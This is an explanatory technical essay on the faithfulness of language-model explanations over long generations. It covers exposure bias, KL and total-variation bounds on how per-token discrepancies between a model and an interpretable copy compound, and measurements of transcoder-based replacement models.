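# Faithfulness of explanations of language models over long generations

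## What it means to explain a long generation faithfully

An explanation of a language model's output is an account of why the model produced that text. It is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the text, regardless of how convincing it is. Researchers built most existing methods to explain single predictions, such as a label, a score or the next word. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes these predictions as the field's main focus over the past decade. Today's models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and many work as agents that run programs, search the web and edit files over hundreds of steps. An explanation that is faithful for one word may not be faithful for an output of that length.

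### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: the chance that this token comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then takes the longer text as its input and computes a fresh set of probabilities. The cycle repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens of a text, the probability that the model writes exactly that text is

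$$p(x_1, \dots, x_N) = p(x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1)\; \cdots\; p(x_N \mid x_1, \dots, x_{N-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The program draws each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts. Each complete continuation is called a rollout. As soon as the program draws a token, it becomes part of the input. The model cannot delete that token, but it can write a correction later.

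A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. In an agent, the model also writes commands that other software carries out, and the results become part of the text the model reads next. An agent trajectory is the whole sequence of observations, reasoning, actions and results.

### Fixed text and free running

Researchers can study a model's predictions on a text in two ways. In fixed-text evaluation, they take an existing text and record the probability the model gives to the actual next word at each position. This is usually called teacher forcing, a term from model training that *Generalization in Generation* (2019) defines as replacing the model's own predictions with true contexts. In free-running generation, the model continues from its own output.

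Suppose a researcher runs a model on the fixed ten-word text "The train was late, so Maria took a taxi home." After "The train was", the model gives "late" a probability of 60% and "early" 30%. The researcher records the 60% and moves on to the fifth word, whose context is "The train was late" regardless of which word the model would have sampled. When the model generates freely, it writes "early" about three times in ten, and a taxi is then no longer a likely ending. It might write "The train was early, and nobody stood on the platform", which is also ten words long but differs from the fixed text at every position from the fourth word on.

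Suppose a researcher builds a simplified copy of this model to explain it. The copy gives "late" 50% and "early" 40%, and its other probabilities are identical to the model's. On the fixed text, the copy closely matches the model, agreeing exactly at nine positions and differing by ten percentage points at one. In free running, it writes about an early train in 40 runs out of 100, while the model does so in 30. This small difference in probability changes the story in ten runs out of 100, and a text of several thousand tokens has many positions where this can happen.

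Researchers first worried about this contrast as a training problem. During training, a model predicts each word from real text, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) notes that the model is therefore not exposed to its own errors until it is in use. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes how one early error can lead to others, since every later context contains it, and notes that experimenters have disagreed about how much harm this does in practice. The paper treats text generation as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's moves, and finds that models trained on fixed text do accumulate errors. It also finds that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text, does not capture this accumulation.

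Those experiments measure how far a model strays from human text, not how far an explanation strays from a model, and the models in them are several generations old. But part of the reasoning also applies to explanations. An explanation's score on fixed text, like a model's, contains no information about contexts that arise only when the model runs freely.

*Generalization in Generation* argues that exposure bias is a failure relative to some standard other than likelihood, and that researchers usually leave that standard unstated. The sentence about the early train is a good sentence, so it is hard to say what mistake the model made in writing it. The standard for an explanation is much clearer, because an explanation should match the model's own behaviour. The copy that writes about early trains too often misrepresents the model, even if every sentence it writes is fine.

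### Three kinds of explanation

One way to explain why the model wrote "taxi" is to use an interpretable approximation of its internals. A neural network passes long lists of unlabeled numbers from layer to layer, so researchers train simpler components, such as transcoders, to imitate parts of the network using features that a person can name. They then base the explanation on the imitation. For example, they might find that a feature for delays was active and raised the probability of "taxi". The network activity that the imitation leaves out is called the reconstruction error. Chaduvula and colleagues observe that such work gives deeper insight into a model but still concentrates on a single step of inference.

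Attribution answers the question by dividing responsibility for the output among its sources, which may be words of the prompt, earlier sentences or internal components. Here "late" would get most of the credit. In a long text, many of the sources are sentences the model wrote itself. A researcher can measure the influence of such a sentence by resampling, which means generating many new continuations from that point and seeing how the outcomes change. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that, to be useful, attribution for agents must answer a different question, namely why the agent took a particular action when it did, given the other actions open to it and what it had seen and stored by then.

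The model may also have written down its reasoning: "The train was late, so she needs another way home." This is the easiest explanation to obtain and read, and it already spans the whole output. But Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such traces are self-reported and can diverge from the real causes of behaviour, especially when tool results or memory updates largely determine what an agent does next. A trace is sampled token by token like the rest of the output, so it may be a story that had no effect on the answer. But it may also be a real cause, because it is part of the input from which the model computes the answer. Experiments are needed to determine which is true in a given case.

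### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work on natural language processing (NLP) had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the program relied on that reason. They suggest that the worst case may be a persuasive reason that played no part in the prediction.

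An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a model's input when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. But the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

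Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness. They argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right about ratings, but it does not rule out experiments. A researcher who does not understand a model can still alter part of it and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

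Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will fail to match the model's behavior on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. They were writing about single predictions. For long outputs, it makes sense to also ask for how many tokens the explanation stays faithful.

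### What to demand of an explanation

An explanation should at least predict the model's output. If the explanation is a program that makes predictions, such as a simplified copy of the network, a researcher can run it and the model and count how often they agree. Researchers usually call this agreement fidelity (Jacovi and Goldberg). Otherwise, a person can read the explanation together with the input and guess what the model will do.

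Showing that an explanation names the right internal mechanism is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many studies assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Taken literally, this assumption is doubtful, because two sorting programs can return the same list for every input but sort it in different ways. The problem is worse in practice because any check covers only some inputs. Two models may both complete Maria's sentence with "taxi", one because the train was late and the other because "taxi" often follows "took a" in its training text. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing "late" to "early", keeping "so Maria took a", and checking whether the probability of "taxi" falls.

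Interventions can mislead too. A common one, erasure, removes the words that an attribution ranks highest, in the expectation that the output will change. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such attributions assume each part of the input contributes independently. If the sentence began "The train was late and the buses had stopped", deleting either half might leave the taxi in the output, even though both halves supported it.

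The strongest requirement is that an explanation keep predicting the output, and keep naming the right mechanism, while the model runs for thousands of tokens on its own text. Drift is one obstacle, because after a single mismatched word, a simplified copy is working from text that the model did not write. Even without drift, a thousand correct explanations of single tokens might still not explain why the model settled on its answer. An explanation of "taxi" takes the word "late" as given, which is reasonable for a fixed text that someone else wrote. But when the model itself wrote "late", a full account of why the story ends in a taxi must also explain why the train was late, and so on back to the prompt. Chaduvula and colleagues make a similar point about agents, whose local explanations need to be combined somehow into an account of the whole trajectory.

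Outputs are now long enough for this to be a practical problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release, the company's newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, in 30 hours of clock time. The better-known time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert would take on a task that an AI agent has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, warns that this is a measure of difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon therefore doesn't show how many hours of model activity an explanation would have to cover.

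### Two errors to keep apart

A model that works for hours will make mistakes, and these are easy to confuse with mistakes in the explanation. Suppose a model computes 17 × 6, which is 102, but fails to carry the 4 from 7 × 6 = 42 and answers 62. An explanation that predicts 62 and identifies the missed carry is faithful, even though the model's answer is wrong. An explanation that works through the multiplication correctly and predicts 102 is unfaithful, because it doesn't describe what the model did. An explanation can also be unfaithful when the model's answer is right, for example if it says the model carried the 4 when the model recalled 102 from memory.

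*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations for tasks that combine images and language, quotes Camburu's definition of faithfulness, which concerns how the model decides rather than how to solve the task correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not score faithfulness against correct answers supplied by people, because a model's wrong predictions need explaining as much as its right ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as persuasiveness, regardless of whether the model is correct or the interpretation is faithful. A plausible explanation can therefore accompany a wrong answer, be unfaithful, or both.

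Over a long generation, both errors can grow. Suppose a model makes a mistake at step 40 of a calculation and carries it through the next 500 steps. Its final answer may be far from the truth, and a faithful explanation has to reproduce that answer. A simplified copy that avoided the mistake might finish with the correct answer, and a test that checked only whether answers were correct would then rank the copy above the model it is meant to explain.

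## How per-token discrepancies add up

The copy that gave "late" a probability of 50% instead of 60% differed from the model at only one word, which changed the story in ten runs out of 100. A real simplified copy differs slightly from its model at almost every word. Probability theory gives an exact total for these differences over a whole text, and a limit on how far they can make the copy's behavior depart from the model's.

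### The chain rule

Write $p$ for the model's probabilities and $q$ for the copy's. After a context $c$, meaning all the text so far, the KL divergence between them is

$$D(c) = \sum_v p(v \mid c)\,\ln \frac{p(v \mid c)}{q(v \mid c)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. After "The train was", the term for "late" is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) and the term for "early" is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4). The other words add nothing, because the copy matches the model on them. The total is 0.109 − 0.086, or 0.023 nats.

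The same definition works for whole texts. The probability of a text is a product of per-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

$$\ln \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_N)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_N)} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Now average both sides over the texts that the model writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole texts. On the right, averaging term $t$ over the next token gives $D(x_{<t})$, which still has to be averaged over contexts. The result is the chain rule:

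$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\big[D(x_{<t})\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}$ is an average over contexts that the model itself produces. The equality is exact, even when the tokens depend strongly on one another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* for a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities, so in effect they run two slightly different models.

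### Whose text to average over

Suppose a copy matches its model exactly except just after the word "Wait", where the divergence is 1 nat. "Wait" might appear once in 10,000 tokens of web text, so a researcher who tests the copy there measures 0.0001 nats per token and expects 0.1 nats over a 1,000-token answer. But the model writes "Wait" when it reconsiders a step. If it does so once in every 100 tokens of its own reasoning, the true divergence is 0.01 nats per token and 10 nats per answer, which is 100 times the web-text estimate.

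The chain rule also lets a researcher measure the total with little compute. The researcher can sample texts from the model, run the copy on them as fixed text, and add up the log ratios, so the copy never has to generate anything. Fixed-text evaluation is adequate for this purpose as long as the model wrote the text.

KL divergence is not symmetric. With contexts from the model's rollouts, it is very sensitive to text the model writes and the copy would not, and it is infinite if the copy gives zero probability to something the model sometimes writes. It is much less sensitive to text that only the copy would write. A copy that starts one run in 20 with nonsense the model would never write, and otherwise matches the model, adds only about 0.05 nats to the total. Swapping the roles of the model and the copy, with contexts from the copy's rollouts, would reveal the nonsense.

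### From nats to behavior

Total variation distance is easier to interpret than a number of nats. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the copy assign to any event. After "The train was", it is 10 percentage points. For whole texts, the event can be any property of the text, such as whether the story ends in a taxi or whether the final answer is 102. If the distance over whole texts is 5%, the model's and the copy's probabilities for any such property differ by at most five percentage points.

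The distance between whole texts is at most the sum of the expected per-token distances, again over the model's own contexts:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) \le \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(x_{<t})\big].$$

If the model and the copy run side by side with shared random draws, they can be made to choose the same token as often as their probabilities allow. While their texts still match, the chance that they choose different tokens at the next step is then the total variation distance between their next-token distributions. The chance that the full texts differ is at most the sum of these chances over all tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to bound how far a training update can fall short of its predicted gain when the model receives a single reward at the end of each answer.

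Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)/2}.$$

The bound gives 10.7% for the late train, close to the true 10%, but it weakens over longer texts. The table shows the bound for a copy that diverges from the model by 0.01 nats per token. The last column is for a different copy, which has a 1% chance of differing from the model at each token.

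| Tokens | Total at 0.01 nats per token | Pinsker's limit on total variation | Text still identical at 1% per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7% | 99% |
| 32 | 0.32 | 40% | 72% |
| 200 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10 | no information | 0.004% |

Total variation distance cannot exceed 100%, so Pinsker's inequality gives no information beyond 200 tokens in this example. Other inequalities give tighter bounds for large totals, but at 10 nats they still allow a distance of 99.998%.

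A copy can be close to the model even when the bound is uninformative. Suppose the model writes a series of coin tosses with heads at 50%, and the copy writes heads at 51%. The per-token distance is 1%, so over 1,000 tosses the side-by-side runs will almost certainly differ somewhere. But the KL divergence over the whole text is only 0.2 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the whole-text distance to 32%, and the true distance is about 25%. When small differences are spread over many tokens, using KL divergence can give a much tighter bound than adding up total variation. Li and colleagues point out that the reverse holds when the divergence is concentrated in a few tokens.

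The distance for any one outcome, such as the final answer, is never larger than the distance for the whole text, and it can be far smaller. For example, a copy that always writes "cab" where the model writes "taxi" can be 100% away from the model over whole texts and still give the same final answer every time.

Averages can also hide serious local failures. Li and colleagues give an example in which the divergence is 1 nat in one rare context and zero everywhere else. As the context becomes rarer, the whole-text total shrinks toward zero while the worst case stays at 1 nat. They tested whether this matters in practice by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and discarding answers on which the two sets of probabilities differed too much. A loose limit on either the worst token or the average alone failed to keep training stable, but using both loose limits together worked.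 A researcher evaluating a copy would likewise do well to report both the average and the worst case.

### The same model on two machines

Even an exact copy of a model does not reproduce its text word for word. If the two draw their words independently, they agree on the word after "The train was" less than half the time. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but not all of the variation. Computers round off numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition, which differs between machines. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example where eight numbers that should add up to zero have 102 possible sums, depending on their order.

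Qi and colleagues found that two programs running a 30-billion-parameter model with identical weights gave different token probabilities. Some of these differences are large. Many recent models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and Li and colleagues explain that a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. In their example, a token's probability drops from 0.9 to about 0.001.

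The effects grow as the text gets longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that always chose the most probable token. Changing the number and type of processors, and how many prompts they handled at once, shifted the model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. A sensible baseline for judging a copy of a model is therefore how soon the model's own outputs diverge when it runs on different machines. If the copy diverges from the model no sooner than that, this kind of test cannot establish a closer match.

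### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Researchers who used imitation learning to train programs to drive and play games met the same problem earlier, because the learner's own actions determine what it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound and derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this bound. If the learner departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each of $T$ steps is between 0 and 1, then the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. The first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps, with a chance of about $\epsilon$ at each, and can then add a loss of up to 1 at every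 step that remains.

Mistakes really are this damaging in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in one such task, where a learner must write the same binary digit over and over. The learner copies the previous digit each time, but flips it with probability $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the learner makes about 10 mistakes in 1,000 digits when it copies from a fixed, correct text. When it copies from its own output it makes about 475, because after one flip every digit is wrong until the next flip.

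Nothing in that task leads the learner back to the right digit. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows no faster than linearly with $T$ when mistakes are recoverable. If the expert could take over after any mistake and finish the task at an extra cost of at most $u$, the learner's total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ must be the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which is one reason to train a copy on its own rollouts.

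The quadratic bound adds up a loss at every step, but for many long outputs only one outcome matters, such as whether the final answer is right. If the whole text gets a single score from 0 to 1, a mistake can lower the score by at most 1 however early it comes, so the expected loss is at most the probability of divergence, which is at most $T\epsilon$. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that the largest possible gap in expected score, over all ways of scoring a text from 0 to 1, exactly equals the total variation distance. The linear bound is no more optimistic than the quadratic one, because an extra loss of $T^2\epsilon$ out of a possible $T$ is a fraction $T\epsilon$.

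Li and colleagues discuss another quadratic bound, which limits the error of a shortcut formula that training programs use to estimate changes in reward. For 4,096 tokens with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence at each, the bound on the error is 1,677, although the reward can never exceed 1. For the same numbers, the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality limit the total variation distance between the two models' texts to 45%, so the large bound on the formula's error is not evidence of a similarly large difference between the texts.

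### Copies too simple to match

Whether errors grow with length also depends on whether the learner can match its target. Rohatgi and colleagues study a learner that sees texts from an unknown target and picks the best match from a fixed set of candidate models. They measure whole-text error by squared Hellinger distance, which is related to total variation. If the set contains the target, ordinary training on next-token prediction brings this error toward zero with enough data, and the guarantee doesn't weaken for longer texts as long as the set stays the same size.

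The situation changes when the target is not in the set, a case statisticians call misspecification. The best candidate may have an error of only $\epsilon^2$, while next-token training, even with more data, picks one whose error is proportional to $\epsilon^2$ times the length of the text.

Suppose, for example, that copy A matches the model perfectly on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and differs from it by 1 nat at every token on the remaining prompt. Copy B differs by 0.0009 nats at every token on every prompt. A averages 0.001 nats per token and B averages 0.0009, so training selects B. But A's total variation distance from the model is at most 0.1%, however long the text is. B's discrepancy adds up to 0.9 nats over 1,000 tokens, and if its errors at different tokens are independent, its total variation distance is about 50%.

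Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth is a basic limit for any method that sums a separate loss for each token. Methods that compare whole texts can avoid it in principle, but the one they analyze is impractical to compute. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can avoid the growth entirely for one simple family of models. Their example for the per-token limit uses a target that differs from the best candidate by an amount that shrinks exponentially with length. It proves that the problem can occur but doesn't show that it is severe in ordinary cases.

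Rohatgi and colleagues give training a weak student model on a powerful teacher as an example of misspecification. They don't discuss interpretable copies, but a simplified copy is also misspecified by design. It has reconstruction error because its limited set of readable features can't reproduce everything the model computes. Researchers who train such a copy have one advantage over the learner in the theory, because they can see the model's probability for every token. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this access removes some of the worst failures, but their guarantee still includes the factor that grows with length. Measurements are needed to establish how closely real replacement models agree with their originals over long texts.

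### Must long outputs fail?

A well-known argument applies similar arithmetic to the model's own mistakes. If each token is independently wrong with probability $e$, then an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. At a 1% error rate, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The argument's conclusion is that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail at long tasks. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) attributes versions of it to Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, who applied it to tasks with many connected steps.

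The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions are strong. There must be one right text, each token must be equally risky, and a single error must ruin the answer for good. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the second assumption. They argue that most tokens follow almost automatically from their surroundings, such as the rest of a common phrase, and that errors which matter concentrate on a few key tokens. They propose two error rates:

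$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key. Take 1,000 tokens, 50 of them key, with error rates of 1% for key tokens and 0.001% for the rest. The key tokens are all right with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, and the other 950 with probability 99%. The answer succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

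This makes the decline much slower, but it can still be exponential. Everything depends on how many key tokens a longer text has:

| Key tokens as the text grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens | Success at 1,000 | Success at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grow in proportion, from 50 to 500 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Grow with the square root, from 50 to 158 | 60% | 19% |
| Stay at 50 | 60% | 55% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text and may level off. Their best evidence suggests proportional growth instead, or at least leaves the question open. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and if that percentage is fixed, the number of such tokens grows in proportion to the text's length. However, a mistake on one of these tokens is not necessarily fatal. They describe the formula as a synthesis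 of other work and say that no one has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

The other reply is that models correct themselves. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 1% at each step and, once wrong, has a 20% chance at each step of repairing the error. In the long run it is on the right track about 95% of the time, and this share depends far more on the repair rate than on the length of the text.

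*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines sequence fidelity as the probability that an output falls within some tolerance of a target output, rather than matching it exactly. For example, a program might only have to pass enough of its tests. This measures the model's error against the target, not an explanation's fidelity to a model. The paper proves that sequence fidelity falls at least exponentially with length if, at every step, the next token has at least a fixed chance of making the output unacceptable by itself. But the proof also assumes that later tokens never undo earlier errors, which rules out self-correction.

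Majumdar does allow for an outside verifier that periodically inspects the text and replaces faulty parts. This slows the decline, and should help most when errors show up close to where they occur. A missing bracket in a program is easy to find, but a misjudged line in a poem may not be apparent until the end. As evidence, Majumdar measured how strongly tokens depend on one another in five benchmarks, and found that the dependencies were mostly local in code and mathematics but spread out in news summaries and stories. However, the measurements cover stretches of only 32 tokens, and the paper doesn't test its assumption that errors spread along these dependencies.

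Models now complete tasks that would be almost impossible under the simple formula. At a fatal error rate of 0.001% per token, a job of a million tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet the 30-hour formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem succeeded. This is close to the ideal case for verification, because a proof checker rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. Agents still fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but METR measures time horizons in human working time, so they can't show how the chance of failure depends on the number of tokens.

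### Carrying out a plan and learning one

Bachmann and Nagarajan make a different objection to the exponential argument. The argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token accurately but makes errors when generating from its own earlier output. Such a model has learned a good plan but fails to carry it out, so software that checks its work and backtracks might correct the errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training on fixed text can also prevent a model from learning the plan at all.

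The test is a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central starting point, and only one ends at a given goal. The model is given a shuffled list of all the connections and must write out the path from start to goal. This is easy to do by working backward from the goal. But training on fixed text gives the model the correct path so far at every position, so from the second step on it can look up the next point in the list. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the model gets little help in learning it. Two kinds of neural network failed the task completely, even on puzzles of the type they had trained on. Training them to predict several future tokens at once, without giving them the answer so far, solved the problem in some settings.

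With five paths of ten steps each, a model that has learned only the lookup guesses the first step and gets the other nine right, so its accuracy on fixed text is 92%. The exponential formula gives it a 43% chance of writing the whole path correctly. The true chance is 20%, because a wrong first guess puts the model on a wrong path. Checking each step against the list would not catch the error, since every step on a wrong path is also a real connection.

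A copy trained on fixed text can fail in the same way. Suppose the model looks ahead and always finds the right path, but the copy has learned only the lookup. The copy agrees with the model on nine steps out of ten but misses the first, which is the only step that shows how the model solved the puzzle. If the model guesses the first step, a faithful copy has to guess too, with the same probabilities.

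### From the model's errors to the explanation's

The chain rule, the total variation bound and Pinsker's inequality hold for any two distributions over texts, so they apply to a model and its copy as well as to a model and the truth. The imitation results also apply, with the model as the expert and the copy as the learner. The debate about exponential failure is harder to apply here because it concerns right and wrong answers.

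Self-correction helps a copy only when the text contains a clue that something is wrong. If the copy makes an arithmetic slip that the model would not have made, it may correct the slip when a contradiction appears later, and still reach the model's answer. But if it writes in a story that a train was early, nothing in the text indicates that the model would more likely have written "late". Self-correction can also make a copy less faithful, if the copy fixes a slip that the model would leave uncorrected.

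The idea of key tokens is also useful for explanations, but the key tokens may be different. A token is key to the model's accuracy if a mistake there ruins the answer, but it is key to the copy's faithfulness if the model could plausibly have gone more than one way and the choice changed the outcome, whether or not any of the options was a mistake. A model's error rate doesn't measure how well a copy matches it at those points. For example, if a model and its copy each solve 60% of a set of problems and their successes are unrelated, one succeeds where the other fails on 48% of the problems.

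## Running an interpretable copy in place of the model

The simplified copies in the examples so far were hypothetical. Researchers build real ones by replacing parts of a network with more interpretable components, and they have measured how closely these copies match the original models.

### From neurons to features

A language model has a stack of layers. One small research model has 18, and a model with 32 billion parameters has 64. For each token, a list of numbers called the residual stream passes up the stack, and every layer adds something to it. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. In "The train was late, so Maria took a", attention might carry information about the delay to the last word, where the MLPs might use it to raise the probability of "taxi".

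The working units of an MLP are neurons. Most of them are hard to name, because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It converts a list of activations $y$ into a much longer list of feature values $a$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from the few that remain:

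$$a = S(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, y), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a.$$

The function $S$ sets all but the strongest features to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the pattern of activity that one feature contributes. Researchers name a feature by reading texts in which it is active.

An autoencoder shows what a layer's activity contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same form, except that it takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$, so it can replace the MLP. A researcher can then trace how a "delay" feature in one layer feeds a "taxi" feature in a later one.

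Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over the features of every layer so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

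Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the sum is roughly a count of the active features, weighted by $\lambda$. The norm $\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ measures the combined size of feature $i$'s decoder weights for all the layers it writes to, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Neither term includes the model's next-token probabilities.

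The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features, with 235 active, and the error was 21.7%. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best version left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the type of transcoder Anthropic had used. These transcoders had only about 1.2 million features, so the higher error doesn't mean the method got worse. The unexplained share is an average, and it varied widely between layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, it was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

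### Replacing every MLP

To turn the transcoder into a replacement model, researchers run the original network but replace each MLP's output. At each layer, the transcoder's features read the residual stream, and the summed outputs of these features and those in earlier layers replace the MLP's output. Attention works as usual. The last layer still produces next-token probabilities, so researchers can use the replacement model as they would the original, including to generate text.

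During training, the features at layer 10 read the original model's activations, but in the replacement model they read activations that nine layers of approximation have distorted. This is the same problem as exposure bias, except that the errors build up across layers instead of words.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest replacement model for their 18-layer model had the same most probable next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Larger replacement models matched the original more often than smaller ones, and those built with cross-layer transcoders matched it more often than those with a separate transcoder for each layer.

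The researchers measured the copy's 50% match rate on prompts they chose to be hard. They took short passages at random from a public collection of text and kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed "boring" tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, on which almost any copy would agree with the model. On ordinary text, the copy would therefore probably match ten tokens in a row more often than the once in 1,000 attempts that a 50% rate implies ($0.5^{10}$ is about 0.001). Suppose that three-quarters of the tokens in ordinary text are easy and the copy matches 99% of them, along with half of the rest. Its overall rate is then 87%, and it would match 24% of ten-token stretches if the matches were independent.

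Matches on successive tokens are probably not independent. A copy that matches every token in half of all passages, and none in the others, matches 50% of single tokens and also 50% of ten-token stretches. The test also used text that people wrote, while a copy running freely has to continue its own text. Finally, a copy can match the model's most probable token without matching its probabilities. The imaginary copy that gives "late" 50% instead of 60% would pass this test every time, because "late" is the most probable word for both, yet it changes the story in ten runs out of 100.

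Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of a network with 0.6 billion parameters. It took its prompts from the memory tasks it studied and, unlike Anthropic, did not select them for uncertainty.

### Errors that compound across layers

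Ameisen and colleagues note that reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer, so small errors in early layers can become a large error by the last layer. The middle layers are often the hardest to reconstruct. This was true of Qwen3-8B-Base, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports the same pattern in an image classifier, where the reconstructions accounted for at least 96% of the variation at the first and last layers and about 86% at the worst layers in between.

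Errors in an interpretable copy compound across layers as it computes a single token, so they affect the copy even on fixed text. When the copy generates its own text, drift between tokens adds to these errors.

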